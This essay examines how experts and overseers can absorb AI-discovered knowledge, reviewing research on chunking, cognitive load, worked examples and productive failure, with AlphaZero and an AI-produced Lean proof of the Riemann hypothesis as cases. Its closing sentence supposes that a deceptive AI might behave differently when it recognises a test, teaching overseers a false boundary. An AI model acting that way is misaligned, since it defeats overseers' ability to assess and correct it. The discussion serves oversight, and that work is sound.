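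An unfamiliar format alone can reduce how much an expert remembers. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Gobet showed 36 chess players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, positions with the pieces placed on the corners between squares. The players recalled much less than they did from normal boards. To model this result, Gobet assumed that players had to mentally move each piece back to the middle of a square before they could recognise anything. An expert reading an AI's result in strange notation may similarly have to translate it before they can use what they already know.

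### Using long-term memory as working memory

A short-term store of five chunks cannot fully explain what chess players remember. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) describes experiments from the 1970s showing that players could remember a position despite interruptions that should have cleared a short-term store, and could remember more than one position at a time.

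In 1995 Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts learn to use long-term memory for temporary storage, a skill they called *long-term working memory*. An expert quickly connects new information to existing knowledge and to cues that will be available later, then uses those cues to retrieve it. A doctor might remember a patient's test results by linking them to a suspected diagnosis. Gobet and Simon's rival *template theory* is that chess experts store large patterns of perhaps a dozen pieces, with empty slots for the details that vary. Delaney regards neither theory as settled and notes that the first theory's predictions are sometimes vague. But in both theories, experts can take in new material quickly only because of what they have already learned.

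Delaney describes two cases that suggest how far such skills extend. Rajan, a man with an exceptional memory for digits, learned to remember lists of 26 arbitrary symbols after only eight practice sessions, but first had to practise translating the symbols into digits. An expert may be able to absorb AI-discovered knowledge in the same way, provided someone finds a translation into familiar terms. In the other case, a woman who had never played chess learned to memorise positions in 50 hours, but she could not use what she had stored to play.

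AI-discovered knowledge usually has parts that an expert recognises, unlike a random chessboard. AlphaZero's games contain many structures that grandmasters know, so a grandmaster should remember a position from one of them much more easily than randomly placed pieces. But the grandmaster may have no stored pattern that connects those structures in the new way. The chess memory experiments measured recall, not judgement, so they didn't test the effect of this gap. Even so, an expert's advantage probably shrinks as more of the important connections are new, and the expert probably won't always notice, because most of the board still looks familiar.

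### A proof step with nine facts

A made-up example shows how quickly the advantage can disappear. Suppose an AI's proof contains the step "this arrangement is impossible", which relies on nine earlier facts about the sizes of nine quantities:

$$a<b,\quad b<c,\quad c<d,\quad d<e,\quad e<f,\quad f<g,\quad g<h,\quad h<i,\quad i<a$$

The nine facts form a loop that would make $a$ smaller than itself. Any eight of them could be true together, so the contradiction appears only when all nine are present.

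If a reader has room for four chunks and each fact is a separate chunk, the reader can hold at most four facts in mind at once, and any four are compatible. A specialist might know three standard results, $a<d$, $d<g$ and $g<a$, each of which stands for three of the nine facts. The specialist can hold all three results at once, sees the loop immediately, and has room for one more chunk to use for reasoning.

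Now suppose the AI discovered the facts in the last group, and the specialist has never seen them combined. To take in the step at once, the specialist must then hold two chunks and three single facts. Under these assumptions, those five items are too many, even though the specialist knows two-thirds of the material as chunks. With two unfamiliar groups, the total is seven.

With a pencil, however, either reader could combine $a<b$ and $b<c$ into $a<c$, write that down and continue round the loop, never thinking about more than two facts at a time. A written intermediate result works much like a chunk. Combining the facts is easy when someone has listed all nine in order, but much harder when they are spread over 300 pages among hundreds of other inequalities and the reader doesn't know which ones to combine.

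### Making an idea easier to hold

One remedy is to teach the parts before the whole. Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002) tested this in four experiments in *Assimilating complex information*. One group studied the elements of a complex topic separately and then saw the full explanation, while the comparison group saw the full explanation twice. The researchers report that "certain groups of learners" did better when they started with the parts.

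The drawback of this method is that learners don't understand the idea during the first phase. They memorise pieces and have to trust the teacher that the pieces will fit together later. If the idea can't be divided into parts that make sense on their own, learners still face the difficulty later, and the method helps only if they have turned some of the pieces into chunks by then. The method could also give an overseer false confidence, because someone who had learned eight of the nine inequalities perfectly would have no sign that anything was wrong.

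Another remedy is to put related information together, as in the geometry diagram. Chen and colleagues describe four experiments from 1994 in which Sweller and Chandler taught people to use computer programs. Combining separate sources of information, and removing repeated ones, helped greatly when the material had high element interactivity and made no difference when interactivity was low. But better layout only saves the reader from searching. It doesn't reduce the number of facts, so a reader without the right chunks may still be unable to combine them. De Jong (2010), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, adds that putting everything in one place can make a page unreadable.

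Removing repetition is the riskiest of these remedies for an overseer. A student who gets both a graph and a formula containing the same information has more to process, but De Jong points out that working out how they correspond can also help the student learn the idea deeply. A second explanation can also serve as a check, because if an AI explains a plan in two ways and the explanations disagree, the overseer has found something to investigate. When an idea can't be broken into parts, a second description may also be the only other way to understand it.

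### Can anyone measure the load?

De Jong's main objection is that cognitive load theory is "hard or even impossible to falsify". The version he criticised had a third type of load, *germane* load, which comes from the useful work of building schemas. When students found a lesson more demanding, researchers could call the extra load germane if the students learned more and extraneous if they learned less, so either result would fit the theory.

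A good measure of load would help, but researchers most often use a single question that asks learners to rate their mental effort, usually from one to nine. The scale and wording vary between studies, and some ask about difficulty instead. The scores also have no fixed meaning. De Jong compares a study in which the best-performing group reported a load of about 3 out of 7 with another in which the worst-performing group reported 2.5. He also lists 14 studies in which groups performed differently but reported similar loads. The theory is about overload, which can last a few seconds, so one rating at the end of a lesson could miss it.

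Researchers can measure load more directly by asking learners to press a key whenever the screen changes colour, and treating slow reactions as a sign that the lesson is using up working memory. This records load as it happens, but de Jong found that few studies used it. Other researchers measure pupil size, which responds to mental effort, but apparently less so in older people, which would be a drawback in testing senior experts. Learners' own ratings of effort might also be misleading for experts, because someone who mistakes a new idea for a familiar one could honestly report that it took little effort.

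Defenders of the theory have responded partly by revising it. Sweller (2010), in *Element Interactivity and Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, proposed that element interactivity underlies extraneous load as well as intrinsic load. Chen and colleagues go further and count the interacting elements in examples of each. They concede that these counts are only estimates, because nobody can measure exactly what a learner already knows, but argue that this hardly matters when the differences are very large.

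This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the theory can explain anything, as long as researchers count the elements before they see the results. The prediction that better layout helps only with highly interactive material could have been wrong. But a researcher who gets an unwelcome result can still claim that the students must have known more than expected, so a fair test must also measure their knowledge beforehand. Counting elements is especially hard with AI-discovered knowledge, because someone first has to work out what the parts of the idea are.

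De Jong also doubts that the experiments resemble real learning. Many participants were psychology students with no particular interest in the topic, who studied it for a few minutes and could not take notes. Experiments had found that people learn better from pictures with narration than from pictures with printed text, but several studies that let learners set their own pace did not find this. *Revisiting cognitive load theory* questions whether the theory is useful in medical education and other complex fields.

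An overseer with a month to study a proof can reread it, write down intermediate results and ask colleagues, so the limits of working memory will mostly make the job slower. They matter much more to someone who has to take control of a failing system within seconds. De Jong accepts that the theory applies to such work, and gives flying a fighter plane as an example. Misuse may be hard to notice even with plenty of time. Notes help a person check a connection that someone has pointed out, but the person has to think of the relevant facts together to spot one that nobody has mentioned.

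## Who turns a machine's result into something people can study?

Before people can store a new idea as a few chunks, someone has to work out what the chunks should be. Schut and colleagues did this for AlphaZero's chess concepts by searching its network and grouping positions that illustrated the same idea. Mathematicians now face a much larger version of this task because in 2026 AI systems began producing major proofs faster than anyone could make them readable.

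### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, all lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. This function is closely tied to the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes never stray far from their expected pattern. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof after months of work with the company's model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper.

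The Lean community certified the proof the next day. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the checks answered four questions Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also reports running separately written kernels, one of which checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

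The checks did not explain the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Claude had also written the argument out in prose, but Alpöge withheld this version as unreadable and said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. A few days later Alpöge apologised and called that figure a joke. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), says instead that Alpöge had not invented the page count, but that such a long-winded text was never suitable as a written proof. Both accounts could be right if the longer text was padded, and Alpöge did admit to aiming for length. Even at 60,000 pages, reading 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

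### Shortening it and mapping it

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorem statements were identical and that the new proof passed every check. The new proof is more than 200 times shorter, so most of the original's 17 million lines were unnecessary. Sernau's group also posted an edition for readers of about 300,000 lines, apparently longer because people need a good deal of material that a computer doesn't.

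Prose accounts appeared almost as quickly. Rubinstein used Claude and two other companies' models to write a guide in the style of classical number theory, which reached 164 pages one day after the release and 265 the day after that. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. By the end of November, McBurnett also listed a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Claude drafted Adriazola's account, which specifies the steps it assumes without proof.

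These efforts have made the overall shape of the argument fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and three main steps. The first step sets a ceiling. Take a weighted sum over the primes up to $x$ and subtract its expected value. The proof shows that certain combinations of these differences, written $G_P(x)$, satisfy

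$$G_P(x) \le x^{1/2+9\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ between } Y \text{ and } Y^{3/2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes and there are suitable values of $Y$ however far out one looks. In the second step, a zero to the right of the line would make the differences grow too fast to stay under this ceiling. The third step uses the fact that zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

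Nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling. The second and third steps use standard methods, and a computer has checked them separately, assuming the ceiling. A specialist in the distribution of primes can therefore study those steps using schemas they already have and see where the unfamiliar part begins. That part uses long chains of an operation called a theta lift and tools from several other branches of number theory.

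Few people know all of those branches. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five proofs written in Lean and estimated that the Riemann proof spans the equivalent of 12 fields of mathematics, with 29% of the links between steps joining different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five, but they are rough, because Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically by the names of files and results. Another map, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used a different automatic method, and its labels agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. Still, if the proof is anywhere near this broad, a single expert will have the right schemas for only part of it, and digesting it will take a group.

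Plenty of people are willing to turn a machine's result into something others can study. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on 1 December.

### Results that people have digested

People got further with some of the year's other AI results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can always reverse the first. Anthropic's model Fable found the counterexample in July, and Alpöge posted it on social media. A mathematician can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output, but this doesn't show where the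 example came from or whether there are others like it.

The mathematician Terence Tao tried to make the example seem less miraculous. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, describes Tao working through it over thousands of words with another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Tao concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that brute-force search had found the example. If the example has a structure that someone can describe, mathematicians can learn that structure and look for it elsewhere.

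A result that Anthropic published in August shows the steps of digestion more clearly. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied Claude's paper, and Anthropic issued a shorter note for experts.

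Anthropic's explanation starts from theory that specialists already know. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery developed techniques for studying the zeros that relied on the hypothesis being true. Others later removed that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The explanation then identifies the central object, a space of functions in which zeros on the line correspond to positive directions and zeros off it to negative ones. It reduces the argument to one inequality about that space and identifies the step that made the new result possible, which was to treat the space's positive and negative parts together.

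A specialist reading this already knows Montgomery's techniques as a single chunk, so they can concentrate on the new connection. They also don't have to read about the 650 ideas that Claude tried without success.

### From the first proof to the right one

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides work on an open problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, accept it and use it in their own work. In the last stage, *canonicalization*, the result enters the textbooks. By then mathematicians have found its natural level of generality, connected it to neighbouring results and given it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. The Riemann proof passed verification in a day and is still at the explanation stage.

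In cognitive load theory's terms, canonicalization gives a whole field schemas. A student who writes "by the chain rule" treats as one item an argument that would otherwise take half a page. Someone had to isolate that argument, prove it and name it before students could learn it that way. The 28 interacting elements that Chen and colleagues counted in a beginner's algebra become one element for an expert partly because earlier mathematicians chose a notation and a procedure worth memorising. Nobody has tested this comparison between a field's theory and a person's memory, but if it holds, people who study AI-discovered knowledge soon after its discovery will usually be learning a harder version than necessary. Overseers may have no choice, because they may have to decide on an AI's plan within a week. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas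 in the Riemann proof to take years.

Tao also thinks that an explanation can be too smooth. AI-written mathematics has nearly flawless spelling and grammar, but it often explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which a young Tao covered in frustrated notes. Tao eventually learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

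That is the experience of one exceptionally able reader, and others may have given up on Bourgain. But working memory is small, so readers do benefit from knowing which steps deserve their attention. An author could show them without writing badly, by marking the hard steps and explaining why they are hard.

### Does an unreadable proof count as an advance?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to understand and share a proof. For most of history, people could prove a theorem only by grasping the idea that makes it true. Readers could then follow the proof themselves, so in principle they didn't have to take anyone's word for the result. On this view, 17 million lines of verified code give mathematicians very little of what they want from a proof. Tao's position is similar in practice. He holds that authors who cannot give a clear,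 expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

One reply is that the proof is very valuable because it settles whether the hypothesis is true, and that understanding can come later. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them now hold without the "if". People can also build on a proof before they fully understand it. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a more general version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the extension still depends on three published theorems.

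Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written proof of the same hypothesis appeared online. About ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean, according to McBurnett. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that one essential step was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the argument assumed its conclusion. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

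Part of this dispute is about what to call a proof, since both sides could agree that mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true and don't yet know why. The more substantial disagreement is about whether people will understand the proof later. For the Riemann hypothesis they almost certainly will, because hundreds of people want to understand it. But OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, and Tao describes a website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has offered to check. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write readable versions. An overseer is more likely to find an obscure result in an AI's plan than a famous theorem, and nobody will have written a 265-page guide to the obscure result.

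### What a simpler version leaves out

When someone shortens a proof in Lean, a computer can confirm that the new version still proves the theorem. Prose summaries have no such check, and they can leave out essential details. For example, Alpöge's theorem also covers relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions, and states that their zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1 lie on the central line. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that "strictly" is needed because some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0. Changing the condition to "from 0 to 1" would make a summary easier to read but would also make it false.

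Naskręcki's ceiling comes with a similar condition. "About the square root of $x$" is a fair description of $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, but the argument works only if $\varepsilon$ is chosen after the supposed zero. The closer that zero is to the line, the smaller $\varepsilon$ has to be. Conditions like these mark where a method stops working. An overseer who has learned only the simple version may be able to apply the method in ordinary cases, but would find it hard to notice misuse.

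The people explaining the Riemann proof have found several ways to keep their explanations accurate. Naskręcki links each step to the Lean code behind it, while Rubinstein and Adriazola state what they have not proved. The most rigorous method, used in Naskręcki's atlas, is to turn a claim from the explanation into a small theorem with explicit assumptions and have a computer check it. This tests the explanation itself, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it, but people must still judge whether the theorem matches the sentence it came from.

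*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how Martin Hairer, another leading mathematician, habitually checks AI output adversarially, traces its sources, and rewrites the mathematics in his own words. When people try to restate a step, they often discover that they haven't understood it.

Most of these methods check the explanation against a formal proof or an established literature, and an unfamiliar Go move has neither. The closest substitute is Schut and colleagues' test of whether a weaker AI could learn each chess concept from its example positions. The test showed that the examples conveyed something useful, but it couldn't show whether the researchers' verbal descriptions were accurate.

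### Can AI do the work itself?

AI is already doing much of this work. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof and drafted several of the guides. It also revised its own August paper to make the proof clearer and add historical context. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction for general readers. In a test that Tao describes, experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems, using models that were public in May, produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

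AI systems can write mathematics that experts accept, at least for some problems. But people may not learn well from it, since an expert referee may accept a text that a student couldn't follow. People also directed work on the main guides to the Riemann proof, and the most detailed guide still had large gaps at the end of November. Those gaps may close soon, given how much appeared in ten days.

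An AI that explains its own discovery also decides which parts of it people notice. Mathematicians can partly guard against this by comparing the explanation with the verified proof. In other fields, an overseer could ask another company's model to look for omissions, though models with similar training may leave out the same things. The overseer could also read the records of the original work. Anthropic published detailed transcripts along with Claude's account of how it reached its August result, so readers can compare the two. But Claude produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) along the way, so few people will read them all.

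Tao thinks canonicalization is the stage least open to automation, since it requires broad agreement among mathematicians about what belongs in the theory. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more optimistic about AI's role. McBurnett describes their vision of AI agents that distil a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can use, with mathematicians as interpreters. The two views are compatible, because an AI could propose a dozen ways to define a concept or divide up a proof, but someone would still have to try them out on people to learn which are easiest to learn and use.

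## What do worked examples teach?

Once someone has reduced a machine's result to readable steps, an overseer can study the steps or try the problem first. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) recalls that in the early 1980s most educators would have recommended trying the problem and then practicing on many similar ones. Experiments on school algebra then suggested that beginners often learn more from reading solutions than from solving problems.

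### Studying a solution instead of searching for one

John Sweller began to doubt the value of solving problems after an experiment with number puzzles. In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller (2016) describes asking undergraduates to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. For example, the only way to turn 20 into 64 in four moves is to go through 60, 31 and 93. The solution to every puzzle was to alternate the two moves. The students solved nearly all the puzzles, but very few noticed this rule.

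Sweller's explanation is that they were using *means-ends analysis*. They compared the current number with the goal, looked for a move that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until they reached the goal. Keeping track of the current number, the goal and the possible moves takes up working memory, which leaves little room to notice what the solutions have in common. A reader of a written solution doesn't have to search for moves, so they can attend to how the steps fit together.

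Sweller and Cooper tested this idea in five algebra experiments, reported in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). The first compared students in Year 9, Year 11 and university. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that looked similar but needed different methods. Sweller and Cooper took this as a sign that skill in algebra depends on having many schemas.

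The other four experiments tested worked examples as a way to build those schemas. One group alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one, while the comparison group solved every problem. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem. The students who had studied examples solved similar problems faster afterwards and made fewer errors. In the fifth experiment, which controlled for study time, they took about half as long as the comparison group and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper.

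This advantage is called the *worked-example effect*. In these experiments, it appeared only on problems with exactly the same structure as the examples, so the students had learned to apply a method without learning to judge new cases. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners form a few narrow schemas and may need a lot of practice with varied problems before they grasp a general rule.

The effect also depends on how the solution is laid out. When Sweller's group moved from algebra to geometry and physics, worked examples helped only after the researchers combined the text with the diagram.

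### The size of the effect

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) pooled 55 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*. The studies compared worked examples with more standard practices, such as solving practice problems, according to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works. The average effect size was 0.48, so a typical student who studied examples did better than about 68% of the comparison group. Examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

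The learners ranged from primary-school pupils to students in higher education, so the result is weak evidence about senior specialists. Immediate gains also don't always last. *Effects of Worked Example on Students' Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems* describes a 2023 experiment with 72 students aged 14 and 15, who improved after studying examples but had lost some of the gain by a later test.

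Worked examples can teach more than calculation. Sweller reports that they helped students learn to recognise designers' styles and, in another study, helped learners of English as a foreign language study English literature. What a Go professional does with an unfamiliar position is arguably closer to recognising a style than to solving an equation.

### Which examples, in what order?

Atkinson and colleagues recommend giving more than one example of each kind of problem and following each example with a matching problem to solve. They describe an experiment in which Reed and Bolstad taught college students to solve word problems about people working at different rates. Students who saw one simple and one complex example did better than those who saw a single example, even when the single example came with written instructions for the general method.

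Variety helps only if learners have enough working memory left to benefit from it. Paas and Van Merriënboer gave students at a technical school either six geometry problems to solve or the same problems with solutions. Some sets contained one type of problem and others contained two. On a later transfer test, mixing the types helped students who had studied solutions more than those who had solved the problems themselves.

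*Case comparison* uses variety to show learners which features matter. Quilici and Mayer used it to teach students which statistical test to use. In one set of examples, each test came with its own kind of story, so a student could choose the right test by recognising the story. In the other set, every test appeared with the same range of stories, so students could tell which test to use only from the structure of the problem. Students who studied the second set were better at choosing the correct test for new problems.

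Another technique is to mark the *subgoals*, the smaller tasks that make up a solution. Catrambone found across several experiments that students who saw solutions divided this way did better on new problems. Leaving a gap between groups of steps worked as well as labelling them, and the wording of the labels hardly mattered. Catrambone thinks this is because the grouping prompts learners to work out why the steps belong together.

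Teachers can also remove steps gradually, giving the learner a full solution first, then one with the last step missing, then one with more gaps, and eventually a problem with no help. This fits the account of skill that Atkinson and colleagues adopt, in which people begin by copying examples, then form rules, and become fast only through practice. Examples matter most at the start and cannot replace later practice. Atkinson and colleagues add that experts may still study other experts' performances to refine their own.

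The evidence on *self-explanation*, in which learners explain each step to themselves, is harder to interpret. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues drew attention to how differently students study the same example, and Atkinson and colleagues recommend encouraging students to explain it. But Barbieri and colleagues found smaller benefits in studies that combined worked examples with prompts to self-explain than in those without prompts. The prompts may have added work when the solution was already clear. Because this comparison is between studies and not a randomised test of prompts, the studies with prompts may also have differed in other ways.

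Prompts to explain a solution seem more useful when the solution is wrong. In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from experiments that compared wrong solutions with correct ones or with problem-solving. The average benefit of wrong solutions was only 0.136, but it was larger when learners received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. In mathematics, Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects from correct examples alone than from sets that included incorrect ones.

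These averages may understate how useful wrong solutions are to an overseer, because a test of problem solving doesn't necessarily measure whether students can spot someone else's mistake. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reviewed 40 studies and found that wrong solutions can teach people what not to do as well as what to do. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, adds that the benefit depends on the prompts and feedback, the task's complexity and what the learner already knows.

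### Trying before being taught

Some researchers think learners should struggle first. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, contrast two ways to teach the standard deviation. Usually, a teacher explains the concept and the formula and then sets problems. In *productive failure*, students first attempt a problem that needs the concept, usually without success, and a teacher then uses their attempts to explain the standard method. Supporters argue that the attempt brings relevant knowledge to mind and shows students what they are missing, so they then notice the important features of the standard method.

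A meta-analysis of 53 studies found that students who tried problems before being taught did better on tests of understanding and transfer than students who were taught first, with an average effect size of 0.36. The two orders were about equal on tests of carrying out a procedure. Tanmay Sinha, who did the analysis with Kapur, told Tech & Learning that teaching first works as well if students only have to compute a standard deviation. Trying first appears to work much better if they have to understand the steps or use the idea elsewhere.

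The meta-analysis also gives a much higher estimate of 0.87, which is meant to correct for journals' preference for positive results. That figure deserves little weight, because the method uses only statistically significant results. In about half the comparisons, researchers assigned whole classes to one order or the other, so the classes could differ in other ways, such as who taught them.

Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) make a similar criticism in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*. They point to three studies that used the same examples and problems and changed only the order. Seeing the example first worked better in all three. But giving someone a problem and then its solution is not the full method that Kapur recommends. It leaves out group work and teaching that builds on students' solutions, and in the meta-analysis, trying first had a larger advantage when either of these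 was present.

Ashman and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments with Australian pupils aged about ten, teaching some before they tried to solve problems and others afterwards. The pupils had to find the most efficient light bulb by dividing the light energy each bulb gave out by the electrical energy it used and comparing the percentages. The researchers counted eight interacting elements in this task. In the first experiment, with 64 pupils, those taught first did better on similar problems, but the order made no difference on transfer problems. In the second, with 71 pupils, the researchers added a step to make the task harder, and those taught first did better on both kinds of problem.

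The researchers conclude that teaching should come first when element interactivity is high. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2020) likewise proposes element interactivity as one of several factors that could reconcile the two bodies of evidence. Age is another plausible explanation, because in Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis, trying problems first gave no advantage to pupils from second to fifth grade, the age group Ashman and colleagues tested.

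Letting learners struggle before teaching them therefore seems most worthwhile when they know enough to make a sensible attempt, the goal is transfer, and someone can explain why their attempts fell short. An example should probably come first when the idea has many interlocking parts, or when the learner would only be guessing. Learners need feedback in either case. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) note that people who make a mistake on a test and receive no correction rarely give the right answer when tested again.

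Learners might also benefit from watching others fail. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* describes a 2021 study in which some students watched other people's entire failed attempts at a problem. Observers with more prior knowledge gained more understanding from the lesson that followed, but prior knowledge made no such difference among students who had struggled with the problem themselves. Recordings of failed attempts might therefore be useful to specialists, though the participants were students.

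### A lesson in accepting early losses

In the reward-network experiment, machines found the rule of accepting early losses for larger later rewards. The lesson below uses this rule because it is simple enough to show how a teacher could combine these methods. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the lesson.

In each problem, the learner has a fixed number of moves. They can stay on the near side of a network and earn a modest reward on every move, or cross to the far side, where the rewards are different. Crossing takes several moves, and the learner loses points on each one.

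| Problem | Moves available | Near side, per move | Crossing | Far side, per move | Total for staying | Total for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full example | 8 | 40 | 2 moves at −20 | 100 | 320 | 560 |
| Missing steps | 10 | 50 | 3 moves at −30 | 120 | 500 | 750 |
| Contrast: fewer moves | 3 | 40 | 2 moves at −20 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| Contrast: poorer far side | 8 | 40 | 2 moves at −20 | 50 | 320 | 260 |
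| Flawed solution | 6 | 60 | 2 moves at −40 | 100 | 360 | 320 |

The full example shows every step, with one subgoal on each line:

- Find what staying earns: 8 × 40 = 320.
- Find what crossing costs: 2 × 20 = 40.
- Count the moves left after crossing: 8 − 2 = 6.
- Find what those moves earn: 6 × 100 = 600.
- Compare the totals: 600 − 40 = 560, which is more than 320, so cross.

The second problem has the same structure but a different story. A workshop earns 50 a month and has ten months left on its lease. It could spend three months changing its machinery, losing 30 in each, and then earn 120 a month. The lesson gives the first two results, 500 for carrying on and 90 for the cost of the change. The learner has to work out that seven months remain after the change, that they bring in 840, and that the change is worthwhile because it leaves 750 rather than 500. Later problems would give only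 the first result, and then none of them.

So far the rule has worked every time, so a learner could easily conclude that early losses are always worth accepting. The contrasting cases therefore return to the original network and change one number at a time. With only three moves, the player loses 40 by crossing and has one move left to collect 100, so staying is better. With eight moves but a far side that gives only 50, the later rewards are too small to make up for the losses. The learner should say what changed in each case and why it reversed the answer.

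The teacher can then give the general condition. Let $n$ be the number of moves, $s$ the reward for each move on the near side and $g$ the reward for each move on the far side. Crossing takes $c$ moves and loses $\ell$ points on each. It is better than staying when

$$g(n-c) - \ell c > sn$$

If the far side pays more than the near side, this is the same as

$$n > \frac{c(g+\ell)}{g-s}$$

In the original network, the right-hand side is 2 × 120 ÷ 60, or 4. A player with five or more moves should cross, and one with exactly four would earn 160 either way.

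Finally, the learner checks a flawed solution. It correctly gives 360 for staying and 80 for the cost of crossing. It then multiplies the far side's reward by all six moves to get 600, subtracts 80, and recommends crossing for a total of 520. The multiplication is correct and the rule is reasonable, but crossing uses two moves and leaves only four. The true total is therefore 320, and the player should stay. The learner should find the mistake, correct it and explain why it matters.

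This last exercise is the closest to noticing misuse, but it's easier than the real task if the learner knows the solution contains a mistake. A better version would mix flawed and sound solutions without labeling them.

A teacher might also let learners attempt the first network before showing them the solution. The problem is small enough for them to make a sensible attempt, and the likely mistake, taking the larger immediate reward, is easy to explain. For an idea with many more interacting parts, the teacher should probably show the full example first.

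### When nobody knows the reasons

This lesson could be designed because the rule and its limits were already known. A superhuman system might supply only the moves, as AlphaZero did for the grandmasters. They attempted the puzzles first, as in productive failure, but nobody then discussed with them why their own moves fell short.

Correct examples can still mislead if they come without reasons. Suppose that in every example game, the machine had at least eight moves and a rich far side. The rule "always cross" would fit every game, and a hundred more such games would not correct it. Teaching an idea only through examples in which it succeeds, as is natural, creates this problem.

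One remedy is to use the system to find the contrasting cases. A researcher could give it the original network with eight moves, then seven, and so on. A system that plays well would cross with five or more moves and stay with three. That would show where the rule stops working, even if the system couldn't explain why.

This is easy in a game with a few adjustable numbers. In chess, moving one pawn can change several things at once, so it may be unclear which change made AlphaZero choose differently. Outside games, the system's choices might not be reliably better than the overseer's. A deceptive AI could also behave differently when it recognised a test, and the overseer would then learn the wrong boundary from the contrasting cases.

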